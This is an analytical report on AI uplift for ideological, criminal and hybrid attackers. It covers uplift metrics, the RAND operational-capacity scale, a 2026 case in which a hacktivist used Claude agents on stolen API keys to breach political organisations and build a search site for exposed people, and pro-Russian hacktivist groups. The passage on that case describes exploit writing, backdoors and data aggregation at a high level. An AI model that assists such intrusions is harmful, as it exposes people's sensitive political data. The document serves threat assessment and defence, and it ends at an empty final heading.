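# Which Attackers Gain Most from AI: Ideological, Criminal or Hybrid

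## What AI uplift is and how attackers are classified

AI uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with artificial intelligence and what the same attacker would have achieved without it. The attacker may be an activist who defaces websites, a gang that extorts hospitals, a terrorist cell or a military hacking unit. The help ranges from correcting the spelling in a fraudulent email to moving through a victim's network with an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out a series of actions). Some attackers act for a cause, some for money, and some for a mixture of reasons that may include a state's orders. AI developers need to know which attackers gain most so they can decide whose misuse their safeguards should stop first, and defenders need to know because they cannot prepare equally for everyone.

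### Uplift as a comparison

Whether a criminal gains anything by asking a chatbot for malicious code depends on what would have happened without it. The criminal might have written worse code, produced the same code a week later, or not attacked at all. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, therefore measure uplift against what a determined person can already do with search engines, public documents and ordinary software. They recommend experiments that compare people using those tools, people using AI as well, and the AI working alone. If the AI alone does as well as the person with the AI, the person's skill no longer matters, and a novice can get as far as an expert.

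Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes standards for such trials, gives examples: a paper from the research organisation RAND defines it as any improvement in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute used it to mean help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvements between versions of a model.

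The baseline can differ too. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for biological and chemical weapons, quoted in ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A new model's uplift then includes everything AI has made possible since 2021, even if the model might add very little compared with those anyone can already download. A developer deciding whether to release a model has good reason to consider that second comparison as well, but assessing which attackers AI helps requires a baseline without AI.

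### Three meanings of "gains most"

Gaining most from AI can mean having one's ability multiply the most, adding the most expected harm, or becoming able to do something one couldn't do before. A different attacker can rank first on each measure.

To see why, it helps to break expected harm into parts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, written at the research organisation SaferAI, use four factors:

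*expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success per attempt × harm per success*

They estimate each factor without AI and then with it, and the difference between the two products is the risk that AI adds. AI can affect any of the four factors. It may lead people to attack who would otherwise never have tried, let each attacker try more often, make an attempt more likely to work, or increase the damage (for example, by helping an extortionist set a larger ransom). *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), makes a related distinction between "capability uplift", which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, and "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous.

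Here is an invented example, with one novice and one criminal group:

| Attacker | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice without AI | 10 | 0.1% | $1 million | $10,000 |
| Novice with AI | 10 | 2% | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Criminal group without AI | 50 | 20% | $1 million | $10 million |
| Criminal group with AI | 100 | 30% | $1 million | $30 million |

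The novice's expected harm grows 20-fold, an increase of $190,000. The group's grows only 3-fold, because it makes twice as many attempts and each is one and a half times as likely to succeed, but that is an increase of $20 million. The novice has a much larger relative gain, meaning uplift as a multiple of the attacker's earlier ability, but the group's added harm is about 105 times the novice's.

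That factor also gives the number of novices needed to change the answer. If AI helps 1,000 novices and one such group, the novices together add $190 million in harm, far more than the group. Working out which class adds the most harm therefore requires knowing how many attackers are in each, and the available counts are poor.

A small chance of a mass-casualty attack could overturn the ranking. Suppose a terrorist tries once a year to carry out an attack that would kill 100,000 people, and has no chance of success without AI. If each life is crudely valued at $10 million, a successful attack would do $1 trillion of harm. AI would then have to raise the chance of success to only 1 in 50,000 for the terrorist to add as much expected harm as the criminal group. At 1 in 10,000, the added harm would be $100 million, five times the group's. There have been too few past attacks to tell these probabilities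 apart by counting, so the ranking depends on expert judgement about a very small number. Murray and colleagues cite estimates by Righetti and Halstead of how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI enabled more science undergraduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza.

The relative measure also fails for the terrorist, whose baseline is zero, because any gain divided by zero is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues, who define uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it, treat an infinite ratio as a warning sign of a new ability and would give it the closest scrutiny. That seems right as a rule for where to look first, but the ratio doesn't show how likely the newly possible attack is. Ratios can also miss large absolute gains. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study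 should be able to detect, and the criminal group in the table, with its extra $20 million, would fall below it.

### Motive, resources, skill and the binding constraint

Motive affects whom an attacker targets and how much damage the attacker wants to do. An extortionist needs a victim who can still pay, whereas a terrorist may want the damage itself. Resources, which include money, time, helpers, equipment and existing access, mostly limit how many attempts an attacker can make and against how many targets. Skill mostly determines whether an attempt works.

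An attacker who has nearly everything an attack requires can still fail for lack of one thing, such as skill, labour, money, materials, access or will. The shortage that actually stops the attacker is the binding constraint, and AI helps most when it supplies what is missing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack has three steps, and the attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of the first two and a 1% chance of completing the last. The whole attack then succeeds 0.81% of the time. An AI that makes the first two steps certain raises that to 1%. An AI that instead improves only the last step, to 50%, raises it to 40.5%, a 50-fold gain.

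A real case from biology fits this pattern. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares published studies of uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one study, AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks done at a computer. In another, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a working laboratory, AI brought no significant gain. The tasks differed, so the results do not conflict. We would expect them if novices mainly lacked knowledge for the computer tasks and practical skill for the laboratory work.

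From more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, Rodriguez and colleagues picked out seven typical kinds of attack and asked which stages had traditionally held attackers back by requiring the most time, money or expertise. Finding an unknown flaw in software, for example, can take an expert months. They argue that the main danger is that AI reduces these demands, which previously only well-funded attackers could meet. They also tested a model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges, and concluded that AI at the time mostly added speed and scale. That conclusion dates from early 2025 and concerns a model that newer ones have long surpassed. The method is still useful, but once AI removes one constraint, another limits the attacker. For example, a novice who suddenly has the skill may still lack the time or nerve to carry out an attack.

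AI can either replace an attacker's skill or multiply it. It replaces skill when it does what the attacker could not have done. The least skilled attackers then gain the most, which narrows the gap between novices and experts. AI multiplies skill when experts use it to do more of what they can already do, such as running ten operations instead of two while catching the AI's mistakes. This can widen the gap. An AI agent can replace more skill if it needs less supervision.

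In January 2024, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), predicted AI uplift up to 2025 for three classes of attacker. In phishing and other deception, novice criminals, less skilled hackers for hire and hacktivists would gain the most, with "significant uplift (from low base)". In malware and the exploitation of software flaws, this class would gain moderately, again from a low base. The most capable states had a realistic possibility of a larger gain, while organised criminals and mid-ranking states would gain least. The NCSC reasoned that such work still depended on human experts and on good training data, which perhaps only top states possessed. The forecast is out of date as a guide to what AI can do, but "from low base" is still a fair warning that a large relative gain may leave novices less capable than other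 attackers. The NCSC used the phrase again in May 2025 in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which added that novices would also improve because skilled criminals would get around the safeguards on AI models and sell them the resulting tools as a service.

There may be no general rule about whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, which show no such rule.

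### Ideological, criminal and hybrid attackers

Governments and security companies usually classify attackers by a mix of motive and position. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) uses a common list of six types: nation-states, cybercriminals, hacktivists, terrorists, thrill seekers and insiders. Each type is associated with a typical level of money and skill. Hacktivists tend to have little money and modest skill, and they typically deface websites and leak embarrassing information. Terrorists can be fairly well funded but have historically shown little technical skill. Lohn also warns that the categories overlap, because some criminal groups take direction from the state that shelters them, and some consist partly of state hackers earning money on the side.

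For the question of who gains from AI, a simpler division by motive works better:

- An ideological attacker attacks for a political, religious or social cause. Terrorists belong here, and so do hacktivists, who break into, disrupt or leak from computer systems for a cause.
- A criminal attacker attacks for money.
- A hybrid attacker combines at least two of political aims, profit and work for a state.

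Two arrangements do not fit neatly into these categories. State-aligned hacktivists act under an activist name and in line with a state's interests, whether or not the state directs them, and their members may be sincere volunteers. A front persona is an activist name that a state unit uses for its own work, and there may be no activists involved. Criminal and terrorist groups can also overlap by cooperating, borrowing methods, sharing members or merging, which researchers call the crime-terror nexus.

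Motive is hard to establish. Investigators see the intrusion, a message and perhaps a demand for payment. Stolen files on a public website could have been posted by a hacktivist who wants to shame the victim, an extortionist whose victim refused to pay, or an intelligence service posing as activists. A manifesto is weak evidence of motive because it is easy to write. Even when technical evidence identifies the attackers, they may have several motives, or may have started with one and acquired another.

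Misidentifying attackers distorts any estimate of AI uplift, because analysts infer what attackers could already do from who they think the attackers are. If analysts mistake a state unit's front persona for a self-taught volunteer who learned to tamper with industrial equipment from a chatbot, they will credit AI with skills the unit already had. They will miss real uplift if they assume a state is behind every capable newcomer.

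### The OC1 to OC5 scale

An attacker's motive doesn't show how capable they were to begin with. To classify capability, researchers often use a scale of operational capacity that *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced. The report, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, is about protecting AI models from theft. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and combines funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and existing access to the target into five levels. Each level includes the capacities of those below it, and the figures are rough upper limits for a single operation.

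| Level | People | Time | Budget | Other means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access |
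| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

The scale classifies operations, so one group can appear at several levels. An experienced hacker who launches untargeted attacks is operating at OC1. The definitions don't depend on motive, and OC3 alone includes famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies. This matters for uplift because one attacker at OC1 may lack skill while another lacks time, and the same AI model could help one greatly and the other very little.

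*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still uses the scale, with its definitions unchanged. Experts consulted for the paper judged several ways of stealing AI companies' secrets feasible even at OC1, mainly because defenders leave passwords exposed or misconfigure their systems. Skill was never the main obstacle to attacking such targets, so AI would help mostly by letting attackers try more of them.

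The levels are also unevenly spaced. The budget limit rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, so "AI moves attackers up one level" can describe gains of very different sizes. The levels are also measured in people, time and money, and AI changes how much an attacker can do with each. An amateur with $1,000 and a capable AI agent may manage work that once took a professional several weeks. The levels are therefore most useful for describing an attacker's capacity before AI.

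## A lone hacktivist against European political parties

In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used AI agents to attack political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The main account of the case is *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic calls the attacker GTG-50029. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for anyone it observes abusing AI.

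The hacktivist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14 of them. The stolen databases totaled an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes. They included records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, payment data, and student applications, some of them from minors. One break-in, at a platform for managing political campaigns, yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist also built a site where visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

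Anthropic did not name the movement, but French journalists identified the targets as far-right organisations (Euronews, *L'IA d'Anthropic utilisée pour pirater plusieurs organisations d'extrême droite françaises*, 2026; Loupia, *Un hacker français a utilisé Claude pour pirater des dizaines d'organisations*, 2026). Loupia adds that one of the 14 was a political party. The search tool's name also contains French slang for far-right militants.

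### What the AI did and what the person decided

For a month, the hacktivist ran the campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service, and so did not pay for the AI. The hacktivist wrote, or had an AI write, a tool that found keys other customers had left exposed. Using those keys made the attacks look like the customers' own activity. To run the agents, the hacktivist used attack software that anyone can download. Anthropic ranks the campaign among the most autonomous in its report, with agents working for hours or days with little supervision.

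Anthropic found that people kept control of target selection across its cyber cases, and the political pattern here suggests that the hacktivist did too. Agents then examined the targets' systems from outside for weak points. It is unclear who thought of attacking software suppliers as well, but this was effective because one supplier may hold data for many organisations.

The hacktivist broke in mainly through a previously undocumented flaw in widely used website software that let an outsider become an administrator. In one session, Claude helped write and debug code to exploit the flaw and build an environment to test it. The code worked on at least four victims' websites. The campaign platform had a search function open to the internet, and the hacktivist used agents to extract the 140,000 records through it.

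Once inside, the hacktivist installed backdoors, captured passwords as people entered them, and tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back. At a media outlet, they planted code that profiled the browsers of thousands of readers, and used it to look for the editorial staff's login details. Targeting the editors was presumably the hacktivist's own choice.

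AI's contribution is easiest to see in the search site. Stolen databases come in many formats, and the same person may appear in several of them with different details. With Claude's help, the hacktivist built software that imported the files, put phone numbers and national identity numbers into a common format, matched entries across leaks and ranked the results. Most of this is ordinary data engineering, the kind a company might do with its customer records. The site held tens of millions of rows, many from other breaches, including national health identifiers and data from the justice system. Claude may not have done all of the work. *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d'extrême droite* (Paquette, 2026), which apparently describes the same campaign, reports that at least one other model, a Chinese one, helped collect and classify the data.

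Publishing was a human decision too. The hacktivist hosted the search site anonymously on the dark web and prepared a separate leak site with an encrypted archive for each victim. These archives would let someone threaten a victim before releasing the contents, although Anthropic mentions no threats or demands for money.

### How much of this was uplift?

Anthropic introduces the case by claiming that AI is "turning low-level 'hacktivists' into advanced persistent threats". The security industry uses that last term for capable groups, often state-backed, that can stay inside a victim's network for a long time. The claim depends on how skilled the hacktivist was before using AI, but Anthropic gives no evidence of this and describes no earlier attacks, training or occupation.

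The evidence is mixed on how skilled the attacker was. Scanning for exposed keys, hiding backdoors and corrupting backups would once have suggested an experienced attacker, but an AI could now have proposed or carried out each of these. The most informative missing fact is who found the flaw in the website software. If Claude found it, AI supplied the scarcest skill in the campaign. If the attacker found it and asked Claude only to write the code, the attacker already knew a good deal about breaking into websites.

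The size of the uplift depends heavily on how skilled the hacktivist already was. If an expert could have broken into four of the organisations in the same period without AI, then AI added ten, for a total 3.5 times as high. If the hacktivist was a novice who would have broken into none, AI accounts for all 14. The figure of four is invented, but the public evidence doesn't rule out either case.

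We also can't be certain that there was only one hacktivist. Anthropic describes a single actor and says that one person built the whole search platform, but Paquette leaves open whether the attacker was one hacker or a team. If it was a team, the case would be much weaker evidence that AI can replace colleagues.

The hacktivist tried to be persistent, and the campaign was a success, reaching a third of its targets. But this success is not directly comparable with that of state groups, because parties, magazines and think tanks are probably easier to break into than the defence ministries and intelligence bodies that state groups attack. The hacktivist's output looks more like that of a small team than of one person at OC2 on RAND's scale. That would be a large gain for an OC2 attacker, but it does not show that they could have broken into a ministry.

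The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* sums up the cyber cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". That is a fair description of this campaign. The flaw was new, but attackers have long entered organisations through faulty websites. Anthropic writes that none of the operations relied on an entirely novel technique.

Little independent evidence exists to settle the matter. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats Anthropic's broader claim that attacker skill matters less than it used to, but does not test it. Anthropic had an unusually good view of what the hacktivist asked Claude to do. But it chose the case as one of its most notable, so the case can't show how well hacktivists typically do with AI.

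### Phineas Fisher and the ceiling for one person

Lone hacktivists did comparable damage before AI agents existed. In July 2015, someone using the name Phineas Fisher broke into Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, and published about 400 gigabytes of its emails, documents and source code. The files exposed the company's dealings with repressive governments, including Sudan's. Phineas Fisher had leaked data from Gamma Group, another spyware maker, a year earlier, and went on to hack Turkey's ruling party in 2016.

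In a 2016 guide to the Hacking Team attack, Phineas Fisher described finding an unknown flaw in a network device after two weeks of work, and put the total effort at about 100 hours. A single skilled person could therefore already find a new flaw, break into a company run by professional hackers, copy almost everything and publish it. The leak was 15 to 33 times the size of what GTG-50029 took, although gigabytes are a poor measure of damage. GTG-50029 did not penetrate any one organisation more deeply than Phineas Fisher had 11 years earlier.

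AI may have increased the number of organisations one person can attack at once. At 100 hours each, 14 break-ins would take 1,400 hours, or 35 weeks of full-time work. GTG-50029 seems to have needed far less time, and also built a search engine. This comparison exaggerates the gain, because the 100-hour figure comes from an attack on a spyware company, which should be harder to enter than a think tank's website. But even if the average target took only a third as long, the break-ins alone would have taken nearly 12 weeks.

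It is less clear whether AI has also increased the number of people who can do this. Phineas Fisher wrote the guide so that others could follow, and in 2019 offered up to $100,000 for politically motivated hacks, but lone activists still rarely produced leaks on the scale of Hacking Team. This suggests most would-be hacktivists lacked something a guide and a reward couldn't provide, such as practised skill, hundreds of free hours or the nerve to risk prison. An AI agent can supply much of the skill and the hours, so more people can now plausibly reach Phineas Fisher's level. GTG-50029 is an example only if that person could not have reached that level without AI.

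The other available cases have the same gap. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes an unidentified Claude user who attacked Mexican government agencies for about a month and stole a large collection of tax and voter data. The article doesn't establish how skilled the user was before using Claude, or whether the motive was political.

Other attacks have also hit French parties. In October 2026, hackers replaced the website of Les Républicains, a conservative party, with a call to join protests (Lazzaroni, *Cyberattaque des Républicains*, 2026). In November, the far-right National Rally confirmed a leak of some members' data, after a hacker claimed to have more than 432,000 records (Lazzaroni, *Le Rassemblement national confirme une cyberattaque et une fuite de données d'adhérents*, 2026). A hacker called ChimeraZ claimed leaks from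 three more parties, the Communists, La France insoumise and Renaissance (Le Monde Informatique, *Un pirate revendique des fuites de données chez trois partis politiques français*). These attacks have no established link to GTG-50029, and it is not known whether the attackers used AI.

Victims have difficulty answering that last question because they see the intrusion but not the tools behind it. ANSSI (2026), France's national cybersecurity agency, wrote that it knew of no attack on French targets that used AI. Such attacks may have been rare at the time, or the agency may have had no way of recognising them. In the case of GTG-50029, the AI company could see what the AI had done.

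### Exposure as the aim

An extortionist who stole the same files would have wanted money for keeping them secret. This hacktivist seems to have wanted to expose them, and a victim could not have paid to prevent that. Motive also helps explain why some of the targets were chosen. A think tank may have too little money to be worth extorting, but a list of its supporters is valuable to a political opponent. The hacktivist already wanted to attack dozens of such organisations, so if AI removed an obstacle that had been holding the attacks back, it was probably a lack of skill or labour.

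The harm fell mainly on the people in the databases. European data protection law gives political opinions special protection, and unlike a stolen card, which a bank can replace, they are hard to make private again after a leak. Some people on the list may face harassment, or lose work if an employer learns of their party membership. Fear of ending up on such a list may also lead others to leave politics or never join a party, even if nobody ever attacks the people named.

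The search function makes this worse because an angry neighbour or a violent opponent needs only a name to use it, whereas working through 26 gigabytes of raw databases takes patience and some technical skill. Similar sites already existed in France. *Données de Marine Le Pen exposées* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes search engines for stolen data that regularly resurface there, and *Un moteur de recherche pirate permet de retrouver les données volées* (Loupia, 2026) reports that one gave out the phone numbers of the far-right politician Marine Le Pen and the left-wing politician Jean-Luc Mélenchon. That site gathered the data of millions of people from successive leaks, whereas the hacktivist's site was a list of opponents, singled out for their politics.

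Leaked data can lead to violence. Cybermalveillance.gouv.fr (2026), the French government's service for victims of cybercrime, reports that criminals exploiting data leaks have kidnapped and tortured cryptocurrency owners, and sometimes attacked their relatives. Those criminals were after money, but the same kind of information could help someone find a political enemy. Whether anyone has used the hacktivist's site this way is unknown.

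Anthropic says it disrupted the operation and that it shares intelligence from such cases with the authorities where appropriate. It reports no arrest, and cutting off the hacktivist's access to Claude cannot retrieve data that other people have copied.

A measure of harm in dollars would include the cost of repairing 14 organisations' systems and perhaps some legal fees. It would leave out anyone who was attacked or threatened because their record was exposed, and anyone who gave up political activity out of fear. If each of the 140,000 stolen records describes a different person, and exposure leads to an assault or a serious threat for 1 in 10,000 of them (an invented rate), 14 people would be attacked or threatened.

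## Pro-Russian hacktivist collectives

Pro-Russian collectives have thousands of helpers, most of whom contribute only a computer and an internet connection, whereas the hacktivist who attacked French parties seems to have had few or none. The best-documented groups are NoName057(16), Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR) and CARR's offshoot Z-Pentest. They attack Ukraine and the countries that support it, and advertise the results on the messaging app Telegram.

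Pro-Russian hacktivist collectives use two kinds of attack. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many computers send a website so much traffic that it can't answer its real visitors. The attackers don't gain access to the site, which recovers once the traffic stops or the defenders filter it out. In an intrusion, attackers break into a system, where they can steal data or change how equipment runs. NoName057(16) mostly floods websites, Z-Pentest mostly breaks into industrial equipment, and CARR has done both.

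### Volunteers and their rewards

NoName057(16) appeared in March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its leaders choose the targets and ask supporters to download a program called DDoSia, which uses their computers to flood the targets with traffic. According to the US Justice Department, the group published a daily leaderboard of the volunteers who had launched the most attacks and paid those at the top in cryptocurrency. A volunteer doesn't need to understand the attack or know anything about the victim. Some presumably join for the cause, and others for the competition or the money. Europol, the EU's police agency, has estimated that the group has more than 4,000 supporters.

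CARR relied less on volunteers' computers and more on paid criminal services that carry out DDoS attacks. At times it had more than 100 members, some of them minors, and more than 75,000 followers on Telegram.

### How far the Russian state is involved

In December 2025, the Justice Department announced two indictments of a Ukrainian woman, Victoria Dubranova, for allegedly working with CARR and NoName057(16). She pleaded not guilty in both cases. Alongside the charges, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory with the FBI, the National Security Agency and other partners, titled *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure*.

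Prosecutors allege that Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, founded, funded and directed CARR. They say someone using a name associated with at least one GRU officer told CARR's leaders what kinds of victims to attack, and his organisation paid for the DDoS services. CISA and its partners are more cautious. They assess that a GRU unit "likely" supported CARR's creation, and that people suspected of belonging to that unit probably funded the group's DDoS tools until at least September 2024.

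Both accounts link NoName057(16) to CISM, an organisation that the Russian president established by order in 2018, supposedly to monitor internet safety for young people. CISA and its partners write that CISM created the group as a covert project, and that CISM executives and employees developed DDoSia, paid for servers, ran Telegram channels and selected targets.

CISA describes Z-Pentest as a new group that used CARR's methods but worked without the GRU. It says CARR administrators who were unhappy with the GRU's support and funding founded the group in September 2024 with an administrator from NoName057(16). The Justice Department instead treats Z-Pentest as another name for CARR. If CISA is right, Z-Pentest may have had to rely on its own skills, whereas a group that still had GRU support could call on some of the world's most experienced attackers of industrial equipment.

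Uren (2025), in *Dumb and Dumber*, puts "hacktivists" in quotation marks when describing CARR and NoName057(16). The quotation marks seem fair for the leaders, who according to the US account are hybrid attackers with a cause and a state sponsor, but less fair for volunteers who believe they have joined a popular movement.

### Many attacks, few disruptions

In its latest threat landscape, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), classed 57.3% of the incidents it recorded in 2025 as ideological, many of them DDoS attacks by hacktivists. Another 29.3% were financially motivated, and 5.9% were espionage by state-linked groups. The total was 8,257 incidents (Pogorelec, *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target*, 2026). DDoS attacks accounted for 51.3% of all incidents and 81.8% of those in public administration, which works out to about half of all DDoS attacks hitting public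 bodies. In an earlier study of that sector, ENISA (2025) attributed 46% of the DDoS attacks to NoName057(16), the largest share of any group.

Very few of these attacks achieve much. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA* reports that in the previous edition of the threat landscape, DDoS attacks made up 77% of incidents and only 2% of them disrupted a service. At that rate, about 85 of the roughly 4,200 DDoS attacks in the 2025 data would have disrupted a service. ENISA considers ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, the most damaging type of incident in the short term, even though criminals caused far fewer incidents than hacktivists.

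Even the count of attacks may overstate the hacktivists' share. ENISA collects its data mainly from open sources, and these groups announce their attacks publicly, while spies keep theirs secret and companies that have paid a ransom may prefer not to disclose it. The 57.3% therefore partly reflects how much hacktivists publicise themselves.

### The police operation of July 2025

In mid-July 2025, police in a dozen countries acted against NoName057(16) in Operation Eastwood, which Europol coordinated. They disrupted more than 100 servers, searched homes and made two arrests. Germany issued six arrest warrants for suspects living in Russia. The police also warned more than 1,000 supporters by message that they could be prosecuted.

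Advanced Television's *EMEA under siege from persistent hacktivist groups* (2026) reports that the network security company NetScout found NoName057(16) still active across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in the second half of 2025. That doesn't tell us whether the group regained its earlier volume, or how many volunteers the warnings scared off. But servers are cheap to replace, and European police can't reach organisers in Russia. The group rebuilt after the operation with the people, money and software it already had, which suggests it was not short of anything AI could readily supply.

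### Intrusions into water, food and energy sites

In late 2023, CARR began claiming attacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment. It first claimed an attack on a European wastewater plant, then attacks on two American dairy farms. Z-Pentest has since specialised in such attacks, and a newer group, Sector16, learned to carry them out by working with Z-Pentest.

The method that CISA and its partners describe takes little skill. Operators of pumps, tanks and refrigeration plants often install software that lets staff use the control screen remotely. Some leave it reachable from the open internet with a default password, a weak one or none. The attackers search for such screens, get in, change whatever settings they can see, and record a video. They often try to identify the equipment's owner only afterwards, and frequently get it wrong.

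Victims told CISA and its partners that the most common result was a temporary "loss of view", in which staff could not monitor the equipment remotely and had to run it by hand. Victims may also have to pay a specialist to restore the settings. As of December 2025, the attacks had injured nobody, but the Justice Department blames CARR for spilling hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water from systems in several US states. It also accuses the group of attacking a Los Angeles meat plant in November 2024, which spoiled thousands of pounds of meat and set off an ammonia leak.

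Luck may partly explain the difference between a typical intrusion and the one at the meat plant. CISA and its partners found that the groups often misunderstand the processes they are trying to disrupt, and can't predict the effects of their changes even when they intend physical damage. On RAND's scale, the intrusions look like OC1 or OC2 operations, even if an organisation capable of OC4 operations helped to set up the group behind them.

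### Attention as a motive

CISA and its partners conclude that the groups mainly want notoriety and regularly exaggerate or invent successes to get it. An attack on an obscure water tank can therefore be worthwhile to them if the video looks alarming.

A series of attacks in autumn 2026 shows how little attention-seekers may need to do. *Refrigeration Controller Hack Spoils Food Across European Supermarkets* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers tampered with Danfoss controllers to make refrigerators and freezers defrost in hundreds of supermarkets. *Russian hackers claim responsibility for attacks on European refrigeration systems* (Okunytė, 2026) reports that some freezers reached 50°C and that 13,000 European refrigeration systems were still vulnerable in early November. By then, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest had taken credit in a video, and news outlets such as Sweden Herald (2026) reported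 the claim.

The pro-Russian hacktivist groups that claimed the freezer cyber attacks may have had nothing to do with them. Shakirov (2026), in *Did Russian Hacktivists Claim Freezer Cyber Attacks?*, found that the groups offered no evidence and took credit only after someone else had suggested they were responsible. Any group can try to take credit for an unsolved attack, and there were many that autumn. Euronews' *Hot freezers, lost GPS and fake bombs* (2026) reports that only three of the incidents on a European industry group's list were linked to a known culprit.

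### Evidence of AI use

Direct evidence that these groups use AI is thin. The Justice Department's announcement of the charges doesn't mention AI, and CISA's step-by-step description of the intrusions includes only ordinary scanning and password-guessing tools. ENISA's summary of 2025 names criminals, state-linked hackers and influence operations as users of AI, but not hacktivists, although the list may be incomplete. In *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*, ENISA expects attackers to use emerging AI models more, and Anadolu's *AB Siber Güvenlik Ajansı* (2026) reports that ENISA has since described AI as a multiplier. Neither statement is evidence about NoName057(16), CARR or Z-Pentest in particular.

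This doesn't show that the groups avoid AI, because outsiders can rarely tell whether an attack involved it, as with the attacks on French parties. The official accounts are also old by the standards of AI. CISA's list of intrusion techniques runs only to April 2025, when AI agents were much weaker than they are now. At least one of the groups' thousands of supporters has very probably asked a chatbot for help since then.

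Even if these collectives used no AI at all, that would not show that AI had nothing to offer them. They might not have tried it yet, or might have tried it badly.

### What AI could add

AI helps these groups least with DDoS floods. The size of a flood depends on how many computers take part and how much traffic each can send, and a language model doesn't increase a volunteer's bandwidth. It could help the leaders maintain DDoSia, choose poorly defended targets, or adjust an attack when defenders begin to filter it. Even if such help doubled the share of attacks that disrupt a service from 2% to 4%, 1,000 attacks would cause only 20 more outages, most of them probably short.

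Propaganda is an easier use of AI. It can write posts in every European language and produce convincing footage of a break-in that never happened. But the groups already reach the international press with embellished videos and false claims, so better fakes may bring them little extra attention, and could even reduce it if journalists stopped believing any of the videos.

AI could matter most in intrusions. These groups can already get into the sites they choose easily, but they don't understand what they find there. An AI model that can explain an unfamiliar control screen could supply some of the engineering knowledge they lack and make their changes more likely to cause the damage they intended. Mechanical safety devices and alert staff would still prevent many accidents. An AI agent could also break into systems protected by more than a default password, which would give the groups many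 more targets.

In the pessimistic view, AI could turn a large, willing and unskilled membership into people capable of intrusions. NoName057(16) already has a model for this in DDoSia, which lets a few skilled people package an attack for thousands of unskilled people to run. A similar package built around an AI agent could do the same for intrusions. If only 1 in 100 of the group's 4,000 supporters used it effectively, the group would gain 40 intruders.

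There are two problems with this argument. Someone who will lend a computer to an anonymous flood may not be willing to tamper with a town's drinking water, especially after a warning from the police. And if an agent can do the work of an intruder, the leaders hardly need the volunteers, because they could run 40 copies themselves. Volunteers would still help pay for AI accounts and make the attacks harder to trace, but the number of members would matter much less than it does for floods.

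The more relaxed view is that these groups already get the publicity they want. They can post on Telegram about a failed attempt to flood a website with traffic, and a false claim about freezers can make international headlines. Learning to cause physical damage reliably would take effort and attract more police attention, for publicity the groups can get more easily.

This is probably right about most of the volunteers, but the groups' history makes it less likely to hold for their leaders. CARR moved from DDoS attacks to attacks on industrial equipment within two years. Z-Pentest largely avoids DDoS attacks, and CISA and its partners think it claims industrial intrusions because they attract more media coverage. A group that wants attention can turn to more harmful attacks once its audience has grown used to the old ones. Any state backers may also want more than publicity, or may hold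 the groups back to avoid a serious confrontation.

AI's largest effect would probably come through a small number of committed intruders, rather than the thousands who run DDoSia. One sign of this effect would be intruders who show that they understand the process they are attacking, instead of changing settings at random. But if a group has ties to the GRU, that knowledge could have come from the GRU's own people rather than from AI.

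## CyberAv3ngers and attacks on industrial equipment

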